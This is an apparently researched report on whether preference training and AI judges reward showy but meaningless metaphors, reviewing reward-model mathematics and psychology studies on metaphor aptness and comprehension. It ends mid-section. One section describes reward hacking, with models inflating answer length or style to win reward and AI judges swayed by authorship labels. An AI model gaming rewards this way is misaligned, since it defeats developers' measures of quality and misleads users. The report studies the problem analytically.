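# Does preference training reward metaphors that sound apt but make no sense?

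## What is being asked?

A metaphor describes one thing as though it were another. If someone calls a fast runner a rocket, most listeners will understand at once, because speed is one of the first things a rocket brings to mind. A listener who hears the same runner called an astronaut might guess at bravery or fitness before speed, since few people think of astronauts mainly as fast, even though they travel very fast. Thibodeau, Sikos and Durgin (2016), in *What Do We Learn from Rating Metaphors?*, gave their raters this pair as an example of a more and a less apt way of saying the same thing.

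Language models write many metaphors, and developers tune these models on judgments of which of two texts is better. The question is whether these judgments favour metaphors that impress at first reading but make no sense when a reader tries to explain them.

### The parts of a metaphor

In both examples the runner is the *topic*, the thing the sentence is about. The rocket or the astronaut is the *vehicle*, and the speed it shares with the runner is the *ground*. In "That lawyer is a shark", an example from *Metaphors' journeys across time and genre* (2026), the lawyer is the topic, the shark is the vehicle, and the reader has to supply the ground, presumably ruthlessness. Some authors follow the critic I. A. Richards and call the topic the "tenor".

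One vehicle can have several grounds, so a reader who recognises the vehicle still has to work out which ground is meant. If time is a river, the ground may be that it flows in only one direction or that it carries people off. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) collected 750 answers from 15 language models to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and sorted them by vehicle and ground. It found 42 vehicles and 253 distinct combinations, or about six grounds per vehicle.

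*Aptness* is how well the vehicle captures important features of the topic. *Comprehensibility* is how easy readers say the metaphor is to understand. Thibodeau and colleagues illustrated it with "My mother is a saint", which is easy, and "My mother is a paperclip", which is harder. *Interpretability*, which differs somewhat from both, is whether readers can state a meaning that fits the context. A reader can feel that a sentence was easy to understand and still be unable to paraphrase it.

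An *empty metaphor* is one that readers rate apt or well written at first reading, but for which they can give no fitting meaning when asked. The paperclip metaphor does not qualify, because hardly anyone would admire it. The astronaut metaphor does not qualify either, because a patient reader can find its ground. A better candidate would be something like "memory is the grammar of light", which sounds good, though it might mean that memory puts what a person has seen in order. We cannot tell whether it is empty just by looking at it, because that depends on what meaning readers can give it in context.

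### From a choice to a score

*Preference training* tunes a model towards outputs that people, or other models, prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, say a request for a sentence about a sprinter's last race.
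2. A rater reads both and picks the better one.
3. After many such choices, developers fit a second model, the *reward model*. It reads a text and returns a single number, and the fitting pushes that number up for answers that raters chose and down for answers that they rejected.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

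Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that adjusts the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains in an overview for engineers.

Fitting a reward model takes a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

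P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters would choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only differences matter, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The fitting procedure computes a penalty for each recorded choice, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusts the reward model to make the total small. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

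The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out a difference in reward from raters' preferences. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer the showier of two sentences that are otherwise alike, a well-fitted reward model will score the showier one about a point higher. The model being trained can then gain about a point of reward by writing the showier sentence.

These data don't record why a rater chose A. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty and much else into one number, and a metaphor is usually a small part of a long answer. If a rater picks an answer because its facts are right, that choice also counts in favor of any metaphors it contains, even if the rater didn't intend that. A rater may also notice a senseless phrase but let it pass because the rest of the answer is good.

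The rater is now often an *AI judge*, a language model that rates or compares texts. AI judges are far cheaper than people. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI preference at under a cent. Anthropic began using AI preferences on a large scale with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model picks the better of two answers according to written principles. The company still uses its constitution to generate response rankings for training, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026). For tasks with no easily checked answer, the Chinese lab DeepSeek has replaced the conventional reward model with the model being trained, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That model grades outputs against rubrics (written lists of criteria), and developers supply only a small set of human annotations.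 *POLARIS* (2026) applies AI judging to fiction, using a frontier model to score long stories against a rubric at every training step.

Leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is the reverse. If that is right, an AI judge that favors empty metaphors would reward them consistently, while the errors of individual human raters would partly cancel out. But if most human raters also favored such metaphors, their shared preference would bias the data just as consistently.

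### Reward hacking

A reward stands in for something that developers care about but cannot measure directly. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward without achieving what the developers wanted it to measure.

The familiar case is length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that raters tend to choose longer answers because they read as more thorough and trustworthy. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models learn from these choices to treat length as a sign of quality. The language model then learns to write longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method increased the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,343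 on a chat benchmark. With a correction for length, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average answer stayed at 1,178 tokens, so the model could improve without writing longer answers.

AI judges can be exploited in the same way. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the judges used in its training preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and that correcting for this before training often failed to prevent the problem.

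Preference training could plausibly make striking metaphors more common, as it has made responses longer. Good writing often contains such metaphors, so a reward model could learn to treat them as a sign of good writing, and language models can easily produce unexpected comparisons. Metaphors are much harder to monitor than length, because a short script can count tokens, but readers have to try to explain a metaphor to find out whether it is empty.

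### A weak claim and a strong claim

The suspicion that preference training rewards empty metaphors comes in two strengths.

*The weak claim:* Reward goes to striking metaphors with too small a penalty for making no sense, so empty ones become more common.

*The strong claim:* Of two equally striking metaphors, the one that makes less sense gets the higher reward.

Both claims assume that researchers can measure how striking a metaphor is separately from how much sense it makes. This seems feasible. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), evaluators rated metaphors for novelty and surprise, then for whether the comparison made sense in the scenario and how well the accompanying explanation showed why the metaphor worked. The researchers could average the first two ratings into one reliable scale and the last two into another. However,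 the evaluators saw an explanation beside each metaphor, which raters comparing chatbot answers rarely get.

A toy formula shows how the weak and strong claims differ. Suppose a metaphor adds r = a·s + b·m to a text's score, where s is how striking it is and m is how much sense it makes. The weak claim is that b is too small. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, a striking but empty metaphor (s = 3, m = 0) adds 3.0, and a plainer, sensible one (s = 2, m = 3) adds 2.6. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would pick the empty one about 60% of the time, even though sense counts in a metaphor's favour. If b were 1, the sensible one would add 5.0, and raters would pick the empty one only about 12% of the time. The strong claim is that b is negative, which would make a lack of sense an advantage in itself. If b were −0.2 and two metaphors were equally striking (s = 3), an empty one would add 3.0 and a sensible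 one (m = 3) would add 2.4.

Fairly ordinary comparisons can support the weak claim. They would need to show that raters choose striking text over plain text, and that a text loses little when its metaphors stop making sense. One more fact is necessary, and it concerns the language model: striking metaphors that make sense must be harder for it to write than striking ones that do not. If both came equally easily, even a small positive b would push the model towards sense. (There is also a trivial route to more empty metaphors. A model that writes twice as many metaphors, with the same share of them empty, puts twice as many empty ones on the page.)

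None of this would establish the strong claim. If raters prefer a gaudy nonsense sentence to a sober one, they may be responding only to the gaudiness. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that OpenAI's GPT models consistently rated pseudo-literary nonsense higher. That finding bears on the strong claim only to the extent that the texts rated lower were equally literary in style. A proper test needs pairs of metaphors that are equally striking but differ in how much sense they make.

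The closest existing model for such a test is *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which examines the spread of contrast constructions, above all clauses with "rather than". In preference data, raters modestly favoured answers containing that construction, but the comparison controlled only for length, and the answers may have differed in other ways that raters like. The study therefore also tested four reward models on the same sentence with and without its "rather than" clause, with a control to separate the construction's effect from that of length and tone. All four scored the sentence higher with the clause, but for sentences from a 2019 conference, only two clearly scored the clause above the control. A test of metaphors would need a control at least as strict, because a preference that all the models show in a raw comparison may hold for only some of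 them once length and tone are controlled for.

### What has to hold

Either claim can be true of trained models only if readers can be impressed by a metaphor without understanding it, raters or AI judges reward such metaphors, and training on those judgments makes models use them habitually. No study appears to have followed metaphors from rating to trained model, so the evidence bears on each condition separately, usually with different texts and readers.

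One study gives some reason to doubt that readers are often impressed by metaphors they don't understand. Thibodeau and colleagues found that ratings of aptness and comprehensibility correlated at .883, so few metaphors could have scored high on one and low on the other. But they wrote all their target sentences to be interpretable, so the study could hardly have included metaphors that make no sense. They also suspect that both ratings reflect *processing fluency*, how easy a sentence feels to take in, which readers can mistake for a quality of the sentence itself. If so, the correlation is between two impressions, and a reader who has both might still be unable to paraphrase the metaphor.

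A rater may enjoy a phrase and still choose the clearer answer. AI judges could also reward empty metaphors that human raters would reject. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges favoured answers with added jargon or vagueness more than people did.

Training might not visibly amplify a slight preference among raters, because developers usually add a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its starting point. But small incentives do seem to change how models use figurative language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes a spread of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to such incentives. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), rewarding a "poetic" trait in about 2.4% of the training pairs made a model's creative writing more metaphorical, and the model gained 40 points in a creative-writing ranking. An AI judge did the ranking,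 so we don't know whether readers could have said what the new metaphors meant.

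## How are aptness and comprehension measured?

To study how people respond to a metaphor, psychologists ask readers to rate it, time them as they read it or decide whether it makes sense, or ask them what it means and score the answers. Only the last method directly tests whether readers can say what the metaphor means.

### Rating scales

In metaphor experiments, researchers usually start by asking one group of people to rate a set of sentences. They then use the average ratings to choose or describe the sentences that a second group will read.

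Katz, Paivio and colleagues (1988) published the classic collection of metaphor ratings, *Norms for 204 literary and 260 nonliterary metaphors on 10 psychological dimensions*. They took the literary metaphors from poetry and wrote the others themselves. The ten scales included comprehensibility, ease of interpretation, familiarity, several kinds of imagery and "metaphor goodness". The average ratings were reliable, although individuals reacted differently. The scales overlapped heavily, with a mean correlation of .76, where 1 would mean that a metaphor's score on one scale could be calculated exactly from its score on another.

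About 25 years later, 90 students in Chicago rated 50 of the nonliterary metaphors on the same scales, and the mean correlation was .94. The choice of metaphors explains a little of the increase, because the original ratings of those 50 correlated at .81. Giving all ten ratings one after another might also have made the students' answers more alike, but when the researchers tested three of the scales with each person using only one, the ratings still correlated at about .9.

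The goodness scale is the closest to the question here, because the Chicago students were instructed to rate how "good, apt, and pleasing" each metaphor was. Goodness correlated with comprehensibility at .97. For example, the original raters, students at a Canadian university, gave "A wound is a fjord" 4.6 out of 7 for comprehensibility and 3.5 for goodness. The Chicago students rated it lower on both, at 2.4 and 1.8.

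A few items departed slightly from the pattern. The original raters thought "Humor is a salve" was about as good as the average metaphor in the set of 50 (3.6), but rated it a point below average for comprehensibility (3.5 against 4.5). An empty metaphor would depart from the pattern in the same direction, but much further. "Humor is a salve" is not empty, because its ground is obvious to anyone who knows that a salve is a soothing ointment.

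A basic weakness of comprehensibility ratings is that they record only how well readers think they understand a metaphor. Averages can also hide the most important case here, in which readers admire a metaphor they don't understand. If half the readers do this and the other half understand the metaphor but find it dull, its average ratings for aptness and comprehensibility will both be middling, and it will look ordinary.

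Researchers have also begun to try language models as a source of such norms, as Pissani and colleagues (2026) did with a recently released set of metaphors. These norms would do little to show whether AI judges overrate empty metaphors, because the same kind of system would produce both the judgments and the norms used to check them.

### Timing the reader

*Comprehension latency* is the time a reader takes to understand a metaphor or decide that it makes sense. In the simplest test, a sentence appears on a screen and the reader presses a key once they understand it. An eye tracker can measure latency without a key press, and it also records which words the reader rereads.

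Ronderos, Guerra and Knoeferle (2021), in *Mediating factors of metaphor processing*, tracked the eyes of 64 German speakers as they read 36 metaphors that used a verb figuratively, such as an opinion that someone had "fenced in". Separate groups of 50 people had rated the metaphors for aptness, familiarity and *conventionality*, the strength of the link between a vehicle and its figurative meaning. Only aptness had a significant effect. Readers spent less total time on the verb, including any returns to it, when the metaphor was more apt, so aptness may matter mostly after readers first look at the verb.

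However, a short reading time is ambiguous. Readers move on quickly when they grasp a metaphor at once, but also when they like the sound of it and don't stop to ask what it means.

A timed sense judgment removes some of this ambiguity by making the reader decide, as fast as possible, whether a sentence is meaningful. Bambini, Ghio and colleagues (2013), in *Differentiating among pragmatic uses of words through timed sensicality judgments*, wrote Italian sentences in sets of three that ended in the same word:

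- "Those dancers are butterflies" (metaphor)
- "Those insects are butterflies" (literal)
- "Those bottles are butterflies" (anomalous)

In untimed ratings of meaningfulness on a five-point scale, the median was 4 for both metaphors and literal sentences, and 1 for anomalous sentences. In the timed test that followed, people were slower and less accurate with metaphors than with literal sentences.

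The ratings also show that a sentence can be easy to judge without making sense. Raters reported how difficult it was to judge each sentence's meaningfulness, and the median difficulty was as low for the anomalous sentences as for the literal ones. The anomalous sentences were easy to judge because they were obviously nonsense.

This method has two drawbacks for studying empty metaphors. Readers answer yes or no without having to say what the sentence means, so someone who merely feels that it has a meaning will answer yes. Researchers must also decide beforehand which sentences make sense in order to score accuracy. Bambini and colleagues therefore aimed for metaphors of medium familiarity and avoided highly creative ones, which might have turned out to be senseless. That suited their purpose, but it excludes sentences like "memory is the grammar of light". Their anomalous sentences can't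 fill this gap, because few readers would admire a sentence like the one about the bottles.

### Asking what it means

The most direct test of interpretability is to ask readers for a meaning. The difficulty is in scoring what they say. Roncero and de Almeida (2014), in *The importance of being apt*, did this in a study of 11 people with probable Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy older people, and their procedure is a good example of the work involved:

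1. Twenty healthy older people rated 84 metaphors for aptness on a seven-point scale. The researchers explained aptness as how valid a statement seemed, with "Politics is a jungle" as an apt example and "Politics is a beach" as a less apt one.
2. The researchers counted how often each metaphor appeared on the internet, up to a limit of 30, to measure familiarity without relying on opinion. They then chose 20 metaphors.
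3. Another 20 healthy people completed sentences such as "Education is a stairway because education is…". Two judges grouped answers that meant the same thing, so that "ruthless" and "aggressive" counted as one reading of "Lawyers are sharks".
4. A reading that at least three people gave became a salient meaning of the metaphor. One that two people gave became a less salient meaning.
5. The patients and the comparison group then explained each metaphor aloud, without a time limit, and the researchers matched the explanations to this list.

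The patients gave worse interpretations than the comparison group. The quality of their interpretations depended on a metaphor's aptness, not its familiarity, and patients who were better at abstraction (such as saying how a horse and a tiger are alike) gave better interpretations. Aptness ratings from one group of people were therefore related to how well other people could put the metaphors' meanings into words. This is better evidence of a link between aptness and understanding than a correlation between two ratings, but it comes from only a few patients and metaphors.

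The researchers wanted metaphors at every combination of aptness and familiarity, but none with an internet count above 15 had an aptness rating below 3.5. One likely reason is that speakers rarely keep repeating a metaphor that doesn't work. The researchers chose ten metaphors as both apt and familiar, but later dropped two from the analysis because they were difficult to interpret. Someone looking for empty metaphors would want the ones that people rate apt but have trouble interpreting, whereas this study's researchers treated them as a flaw in the materials.

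Scoring against a list of common answers rewards agreement, so a reader who finds an original but sensible meaning may get little credit. The method can also give too much credit, because people who are asked for a meaning tend to come up with one. Someone who read "Education is a stairway" with a vague feeling of approval might work out what education and stairways have in common only when the researcher asks, and the score would not show that the feeling came first.

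A multiple-choice test can also make people seem to understand less than they do. In an early study that Roncero and de Almeida describe, seven patients chose pictures to match phrases such as "a heavy heart". They picked the figurative picture (a man crying) 45% of the time and the literal one (a person struggling under a large red heart) 44% of the time. Patients generally do better when they explain a figurative phrase in their own words, perhaps because no literal picture distracts them.

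### Does aptness speed up comprehension?

Researchers have long disputed what makes a metaphor easy to understand, and the main candidates are aptness and conventionality. "Blockbuster" is a conventional vehicle, since most people take it to mean a commercial success without thinking of an exploding city block. Roncero and de Almeida point out that "John is a rail" has no clear figurative meaning, but "That fashion model is a rail" is easy to understand because thinness is a salient feature of both fashion models and rails. The second sentence is apt even though "rail" is not a conventional vehicle.

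Bowdle and Gentner (2005) argued for conventionality. According to their "career of metaphor" hypothesis, readers understand a new metaphor by comparing the topic with the vehicle. After enough repetition, the vehicle acquires a second, figurative meaning, and readers can instead put the topic into a category, such as successful films.

They reported three experiments, which Rákosi (2019) reconstructs in detail in *Foundational quandaries in Cognitive Linguistics*. In the first, people rated how they preferred to express a comparison, on a scale from 1 for a simile ("Friendship is like a wine") to 10 for a metaphor ("Friendship is a wine"). Glucksberg and Haught (2006) give the averages as 2.81 for novel vehicles and 4.35 for conventional ones. As predicted, the average was closer to the metaphor end for conventional vehicles, but both averages are on the simile side of the scale.

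The second experiment timed how long thirty-two people took to understand a sentence. They pressed a key when they understood it and then typed an interpretation. They were quicker with conventional vehicles. They also understood novel comparisons faster as similes and conventional ones faster as metaphors, as the hypothesis predicts. In the third experiment, people read several new similes with the same vehicle ("An acrobat is like a butterfly", "A figure skater is like a butterfly") and completed another themselves. Afterwards they were more willing to accept that vehicle in a metaphor, as though this brief practice had begun to make it conventional.

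Jones and Estes (2006), in *Roosters, robins, and alarm clocks*, used much the same methods but got a different result. They paired more apt sentences with less apt ones and included both conventional and novel vehicles. People pressed the spacebar when they had an interpretation, typed it, and rated how easily it came to them. Aptness predicted both speed and ease, while conventionality did not reliably predict either.

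Rákosi finds weaknesses in both sets of experiments. Bowdle and Gentner had only 16 participants in their first experiment and analyzed aptness only after the fact. Some of Jones and Estes's pairs did not contrast high with low aptness. The two sentences scored 2.76 and 1.90 out of 7 in one pair, and 6.48 and 5.69 in another. Conventionality also had some effect on Jones and Estes's comprehension times, though it was significant only when they averaged by participant. In both laboratories, readers knew that they would have to type an interpretation, so the times may include some of the time spent putting it into words. Rákosi considers Jones and Estes's data more plausible but concludes that the experiments don't justify choosing between the two accounts.

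Other work gives more support to aptness. Ronderos and colleagues found an effect of aptness alone. In *Processing metaphor*, Dulcinati, Mazzarella and colleagues found no clear effect of conventionality on the choice between simile and metaphor when they controlled for aptness.

Rákosi also combined the experiments in a statistical meta-analysis, with separate analyses for the choice between simile and metaphor, comprehension times and comprehensibility ratings. This method can even out errors peculiar to one experiment. As she points out, it cannot remove errors that all or most of the experiments share, or settle disputes about concepts. *On the Impact of Aptness, Conventionality and Familiarity on Metaphor Processing* (2020), which published the analysis, still described the experimental evidence as diverging and the three concepts as controversial.

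Experiments on aptness usually measure it by asking people for ratings, which is a possible source of error. If people call a metaphor apt because they understood it quickly, ratings of aptness will predict speed even if aptness does nothing to cause it. A meta-analysis would estimate the correlation more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether aptness speeds comprehension or quick comprehension raises the ratings. So the dispute over conventionality remains open, but both sides' results are compatible with a fairly robust association between rated aptness and quick comprehension.

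### What a rating of aptness records

In 2016, Thibodeau and colleagues tested whether changing only a metaphor's context would change its ratings. Of the 1,200 people they recruited online, 1,193 completed the task properly. Each item began with one of three versions of a short description. In one item, about crime spreading from big cities to small towns, the versions described crime as an epidemic that "can't be cured", a beast "roaring out of control", or, literally, a problem that "can't be solved". A metaphor followed, either "There is no antidote strong enough to cure it" or "There is no cage strong enough to restrain it".

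The word "antidote" *matched* "epidemic", made a *mixed* metaphor with "beast", and had a *literal* context after "problem". Each rater saw 36 items, 12 in each kind of context, and rated the key word on seven-point scales. Some raters judged only aptness, while the others judged comprehensibility, conventionality, surprisingness and metaphoricity (how figurative the word seemed).

The researchers then ran a principal components analysis, which finds a few underlying quantities that explain most of the variation in a larger set. Two components explained 92.8% of the variance in the ratings. The first, which they called processing fluency, explained 74.1%, and the second, which they called figurativeness, 18.6%. The table gives the correlation of each rating with aptness and with the two components.

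| Rating | Aptness | Processing fluency | Figurativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | .883 | .969 | .021 |
| Conventionality | .766 | .933 | −.187 |
| Aptness | – | .928 | .055 |
| Surprisingness | −.821 | −.919 | .311 |
| Metaphoricity | .422 | .436 | .893 |

Different people rated aptness and comprehensibility, so the correlation of .883 cannot come from raters repeating their answer from one scale on the other. If both ratings followed a bell curve, a metaphor one standard deviation above average in aptness would have only about a 3% chance of being below average in comprehensibility. Even a metaphor in that 3% would be one that the researchers intended to be interpretable.

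Surprising metaphors tended to score low on aptness, so people who are asked how apt a metaphor is do not seem to be reporting how striking it is. People who choose the better of two chatbot answers have no definition of aptness to follow and may rate surprising metaphors more favorably. Aptness norms could therefore underestimate how much a showy metaphor appeals to them.

The same metaphors scored much higher on the first component, processing fluency, after a matched context than after a mixed or literal one, and the latter two did not differ significantly. The standardized effect of a matched context compared with a mixed one was 1.52 for fluency and 0.45 for figurativeness. Thibodeau and colleagues took this as evidence that aptness ratings partly measure fluency. On this view, using aptness ratings to predict reading speed means using one measure of fluency to predict another.

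The 2016 experiment did not time participants, but the first of two experiments in *Are Subjective Ratings Of Metaphors A Red Herring?* (Thibodeau, Sikos and Durgin, 2018) did. It found that changing the context affected how quickly people understood the metaphors. In the second experiment, the same change affected people's ratings of aptness and familiarity.

The idea goes back to four experiments in *Metaphor Aptness And Conventionality* (Thibodeau and Durgin, 2011), which made metaphors easier to process by first giving people other sentences that used the vehicle in a similar sense. People read "Education is a lantern" faster after sentences like "A mentor is a lantern", where "lantern" presumably also stands for guidance. They did not read it faster after "A camp light is a lantern", which uses the word literally, or "A flag is a lantern", which gives it a different figurative meaning.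 Aptness ratings also rose when people had already seen the same mapping between topic and vehicle, but seeing the vehicle alone was not enough.

These experiments only partly support the suspicion about empty metaphors. They show that a metaphor's aptness rating can rise even when its wording stays the same. But the rating rose because earlier sentences had prepared readers for the ground, so readers probably understood the metaphor better too. For a feeling of ease to explain why readers admire an empty metaphor, it would have to come from something else, such as rhythm or a familiar sentence pattern, which these experiments did not test.

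Thibodeau and Durgin also compared published aptness ratings with counts of each vehicle's features. Ratings rose with the number of features that fitted the topic and fell strongly with the number that did not. They took this as evidence that the ratings don't measure aptness as theorists define it, because people were also counting the features that didn't fit. Rákosi prefers to account for those features by defining aptness as the proportion of the vehicle's salient features that seem to apply. She also thinks it premature to conclude from an effect of context that aptness is not a distinct quality. On either view, raters paid attention to content as well as ease, so a vehicle with almost nothing in common with its topic should have scored badly.

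### Preferring a metaphor to a simile

The title of Chiappe, Kennedy and Chiappe (2003), *Aptness is more important than comprehensibility in preference for metaphors and similes*, is easy to misread as a claim that people like apt metaphors even when they can't understand them. That would be close to the effect examined in this report.

"Preference" here means preferring the metaphor form to the simile form, as in Bowdle and Gentner's first experiment. A reader who prefers "Friendship is a wine" to "Friendship is like a wine" has chosen between two grammatical forms of the same comparison, and may still think the comparison is poor. Researchers have to ask separately whether readers like a metaphor and whether they find it beautiful. McQuire, McCollum and Chatterjee (2016) had people rate beauty separately from aptness.

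The paper therefore provides no evidence on whether people prefer an answer with an empty metaphor to one with a sensible metaphor or no metaphor. In preference training, the two answers usually differ in content as well as wording.

### Where aptness and comprehension could separate

For ordinary metaphors, aptness and comprehension rise together, so raters who chose the more apt of two metaphors would usually choose the more comprehensible one too. This counts against any simple version of the claim that preference training rewards metaphors that sound apt but make no sense. The claim requires conditions in which a more apt metaphor is not also easier to understand.

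Such conditions may exist outside these experiments. Researchers often remove metaphors that are too hard to interpret, but a language model can write a sentence that nobody has checked for meaning. Participants who know they will have to explain a metaphor also have a reason to look for its ground, while someone comparing two long answers may not. Readers might also think an obscure sentence is deep because of who seems to have written it or where it appears. The next step is to test whether people in such conditions admire sentences they cannot explain.

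## Do readers admire metaphors they do not understand?

The distinction between comprehending a metaphor (working out what it means) and appreciating it (finding it good) goes back at least to Gerrig and Healy's *Dual Processes in Metaphor Understanding* (1983).

In one study, researchers changed the order in which readers met a metaphor's topic and vehicle. In "Drops of molten silver filled the night sky", readers reach the vehicle, "drops of molten silver", before any hint that the sentence is about stars. In "The night sky was filled with drops of molten silver", the hint comes first. This order can affect reading time, according to *Gibbs* (2012), a blogger's notes on a book by the psychologist Raymond Gibbs. Lowder and Gordon (2013) cite the same study for a different point, that readers with enough context reach a figurative meaning as quickly as a literal one. The two findings are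 compatible, because a sentence that starts with its topic gives readers some context before the vehicle.

Gerrig returned to the subject in *Empirical constraints on computational theories of metaphor* (1989), which lists the separation of comprehension and appreciation among the facts that any computer model of metaphor has to account for.

But readers can understand a metaphor without appreciating it, or the reverse. Most people understand "Politics is a jungle" at once and think little of it. With an empty metaphor, readers would have to appreciate what they don't understand. An experiment on word order can't show that they do, because the sentence about the stars has an obvious meaning in both versions.

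### A poet's name

Gibbs, Kushner and Mills (1991) came closer to testing this by varying who readers thought had written a set of comparisons. Some comparisons were metaphorical ("A family album is like a museum"), some literal ("An art gallery is like a museum") and some anomalous ("A tortoise shell is like an art gallery"). The researchers told some readers that famous twentieth-century poets had written the sentences, and others that a computer program had put them together at random from a list of words.

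People who believed that poets had written the metaphors rated them as more meaningful. They were also quicker to decide in a speeded test that the metaphors had a meaning, and they wrote more interpretations when asked. The poets' names seem to have encouraged readers to look for a meaning, and in sentences like the one about the family album, they found one. These readers were not being gullible, since the names helped them understand the metaphors.

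The anomalous comparisons are more like empty metaphors. Believing that poets had written them made readers slower to reject them, but that hesitation does not show that readers admired them.

Miall (2003), reviewing a book by Gibbs, objected that the difference in speed does not show that readers consider an author's intentions in the first moments of reading. The author's name might affect readers later, by making them more willing to accept whatever interpretation they have reached. The timing hardly matters for preference training, because a rater reports only the final judgment.

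Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested authorship labels on 556 people and 13 language models. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write its own version of each. Participants chose the passage that better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and others saw swapped labels.

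People chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when it was correctly labeled, 55.3% when there were no labels, and 61.5% when the label credited it to Queneau. The labels shifted the language models' choices much more, from 29.8% with the correct label to 64.1% with the false one.

Swapping the labels helps one passage and hurts the other, so these differences of 13.7 and 34.3 percentage points overstate a label's effect in a single comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two passages were equally good and one was labeled human and the other AI, people would pick the passage labeled human about 57% of the time, and the models would pick it about 67% of the time.

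One of the styles was a lipogram, a text written without the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. People chose it less often when its label credited a human (6 of 33 choices, against 12 of 31 with the correct label), while the models chose it about twice as often (23 of 36, against 11 of 38). The human numbers are small, but they suggest that a label influences people less when they can check for a fault themselves, which is much harder when the fault is a missing meaning rather than a forbidden letter.

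The models also had to justify their choices. In a second study, with 14 models, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of paired judgments, and the models often cited the same criterion to defend the opposite text. When a model cited vocabulary under both sets of labels, for instance, it defended the opposite text after the swap about 30% of the time. The labels affected arguments about clarity least, reversing them only 9% of the time, and clarity is what an empty metaphor lacks. Since the task was to match a style, the study doesn't show whether a label can make a senseless metaphor seem meaningful.

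### Sentences that nobody meant

Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, tested sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which websites had assembled from random buzzwords. The sentences are grammatical and their words have lofty associations, but nobody meant anything by them. In the first study, people rated how profound such sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about 27% of participants gave an average of 3 or more.

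A later experiment in the same paper is more useful here because it added motivational quotations and mundane statements of fact. People found the random sentences more profound than the mundane ones but less profound than the quotations. This fits the weak claim, since the random sentences got some credit for their style alone and the quotations, which had both a lofty style and a meaning, got more. The result also counts against the strong claim, but not decisively, because the researchers had not matched the quotations and the random sentences for how striking they were.

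The participants did not have to say what the sentences meant. Some may have admired a sentence they couldn't explain, while others may have found a meaning in it. A determined reader could take "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to mean that a person at peace is less troubled by events. These studies therefore show that people give credit to sentences written without a meaning, which is slightly different from giving credit to sentences in which they can find none. Asking people how profound a sentence is also hints that it might be profound.

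Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Bullshit Makes the Art Grow Profounder*, used similar phrases as titles for abstract art. People saw an image with a randomly generated, pseudo-profound title such as "The Deaf Echo", a plain title such as "Canvas 8", or no title. Only the pseudo-profound titles made the images seem more profound. They had this effect on both computer-generated images and the work of real artists.

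In this case an obscure title raised people's opinion of the abstract image next to it. An empty metaphor might do the same for the paragraph around it, which would matter for preference training because raters judge whole answers. But an abstract image makes no claims that an obscure title could confuse. Most chatbot answers do make claims, and a reader trying to follow them may find an obscure phrase irritating.

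### Why obscurity might earn respect

Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, explained in *The Guru Effect* (2010) how obscurity can work in an author's favour. In ordinary communication, people expect the effort of understanding to be worthwhile. Most readers give up on an obscure text by a stranger, but if they already trust the author, they assume the text is worth the effort and take its difficulty as a sign of how much it contains. They can accept that the author has said something deep before they know what it is. As they puzzle over the text, they also have thoughts of their own, which they may credit to the author.

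Groups make this worse. Each admirer sees that others admire the author, which looks like independent evidence that the text is good, and anyone who admits to finding no meaning in it risks looking slow.

If Sperber is right, obscurity should help authors whom readers already respect and harm everyone else. Readers' patience with the supposed poets in the 1991 study fits this. The random buzzwords fit less well, because they had no author for readers to trust. Perhaps words like "infinite" and "wholeness" remind readers of spiritual teachers, so readers give them some of the trust they would give a respected author. If so, any writer who imitates the style could get the same effect, and language models are good at imitating styles.

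### When sense and liking go together

Littlemore, Perez-Sobrino and colleagues (2018), in *What makes a good metaphor?*, found almost no sign that readers admire metaphors they do not understand. They showed 60 metaphors to 61 native speakers of English, Spanish or Mandarin Chinese. People had written ten of the metaphors. A Twitter bot had generated the other fifty by filling the pattern "X is a Y" with more or less random words, as in "love is a comforting fire". Participants said whether each metaphor made sense and how meaningful it was, rated its quality on a row of frowning to smiling faces, and guessed whether a person or a computer had written it.

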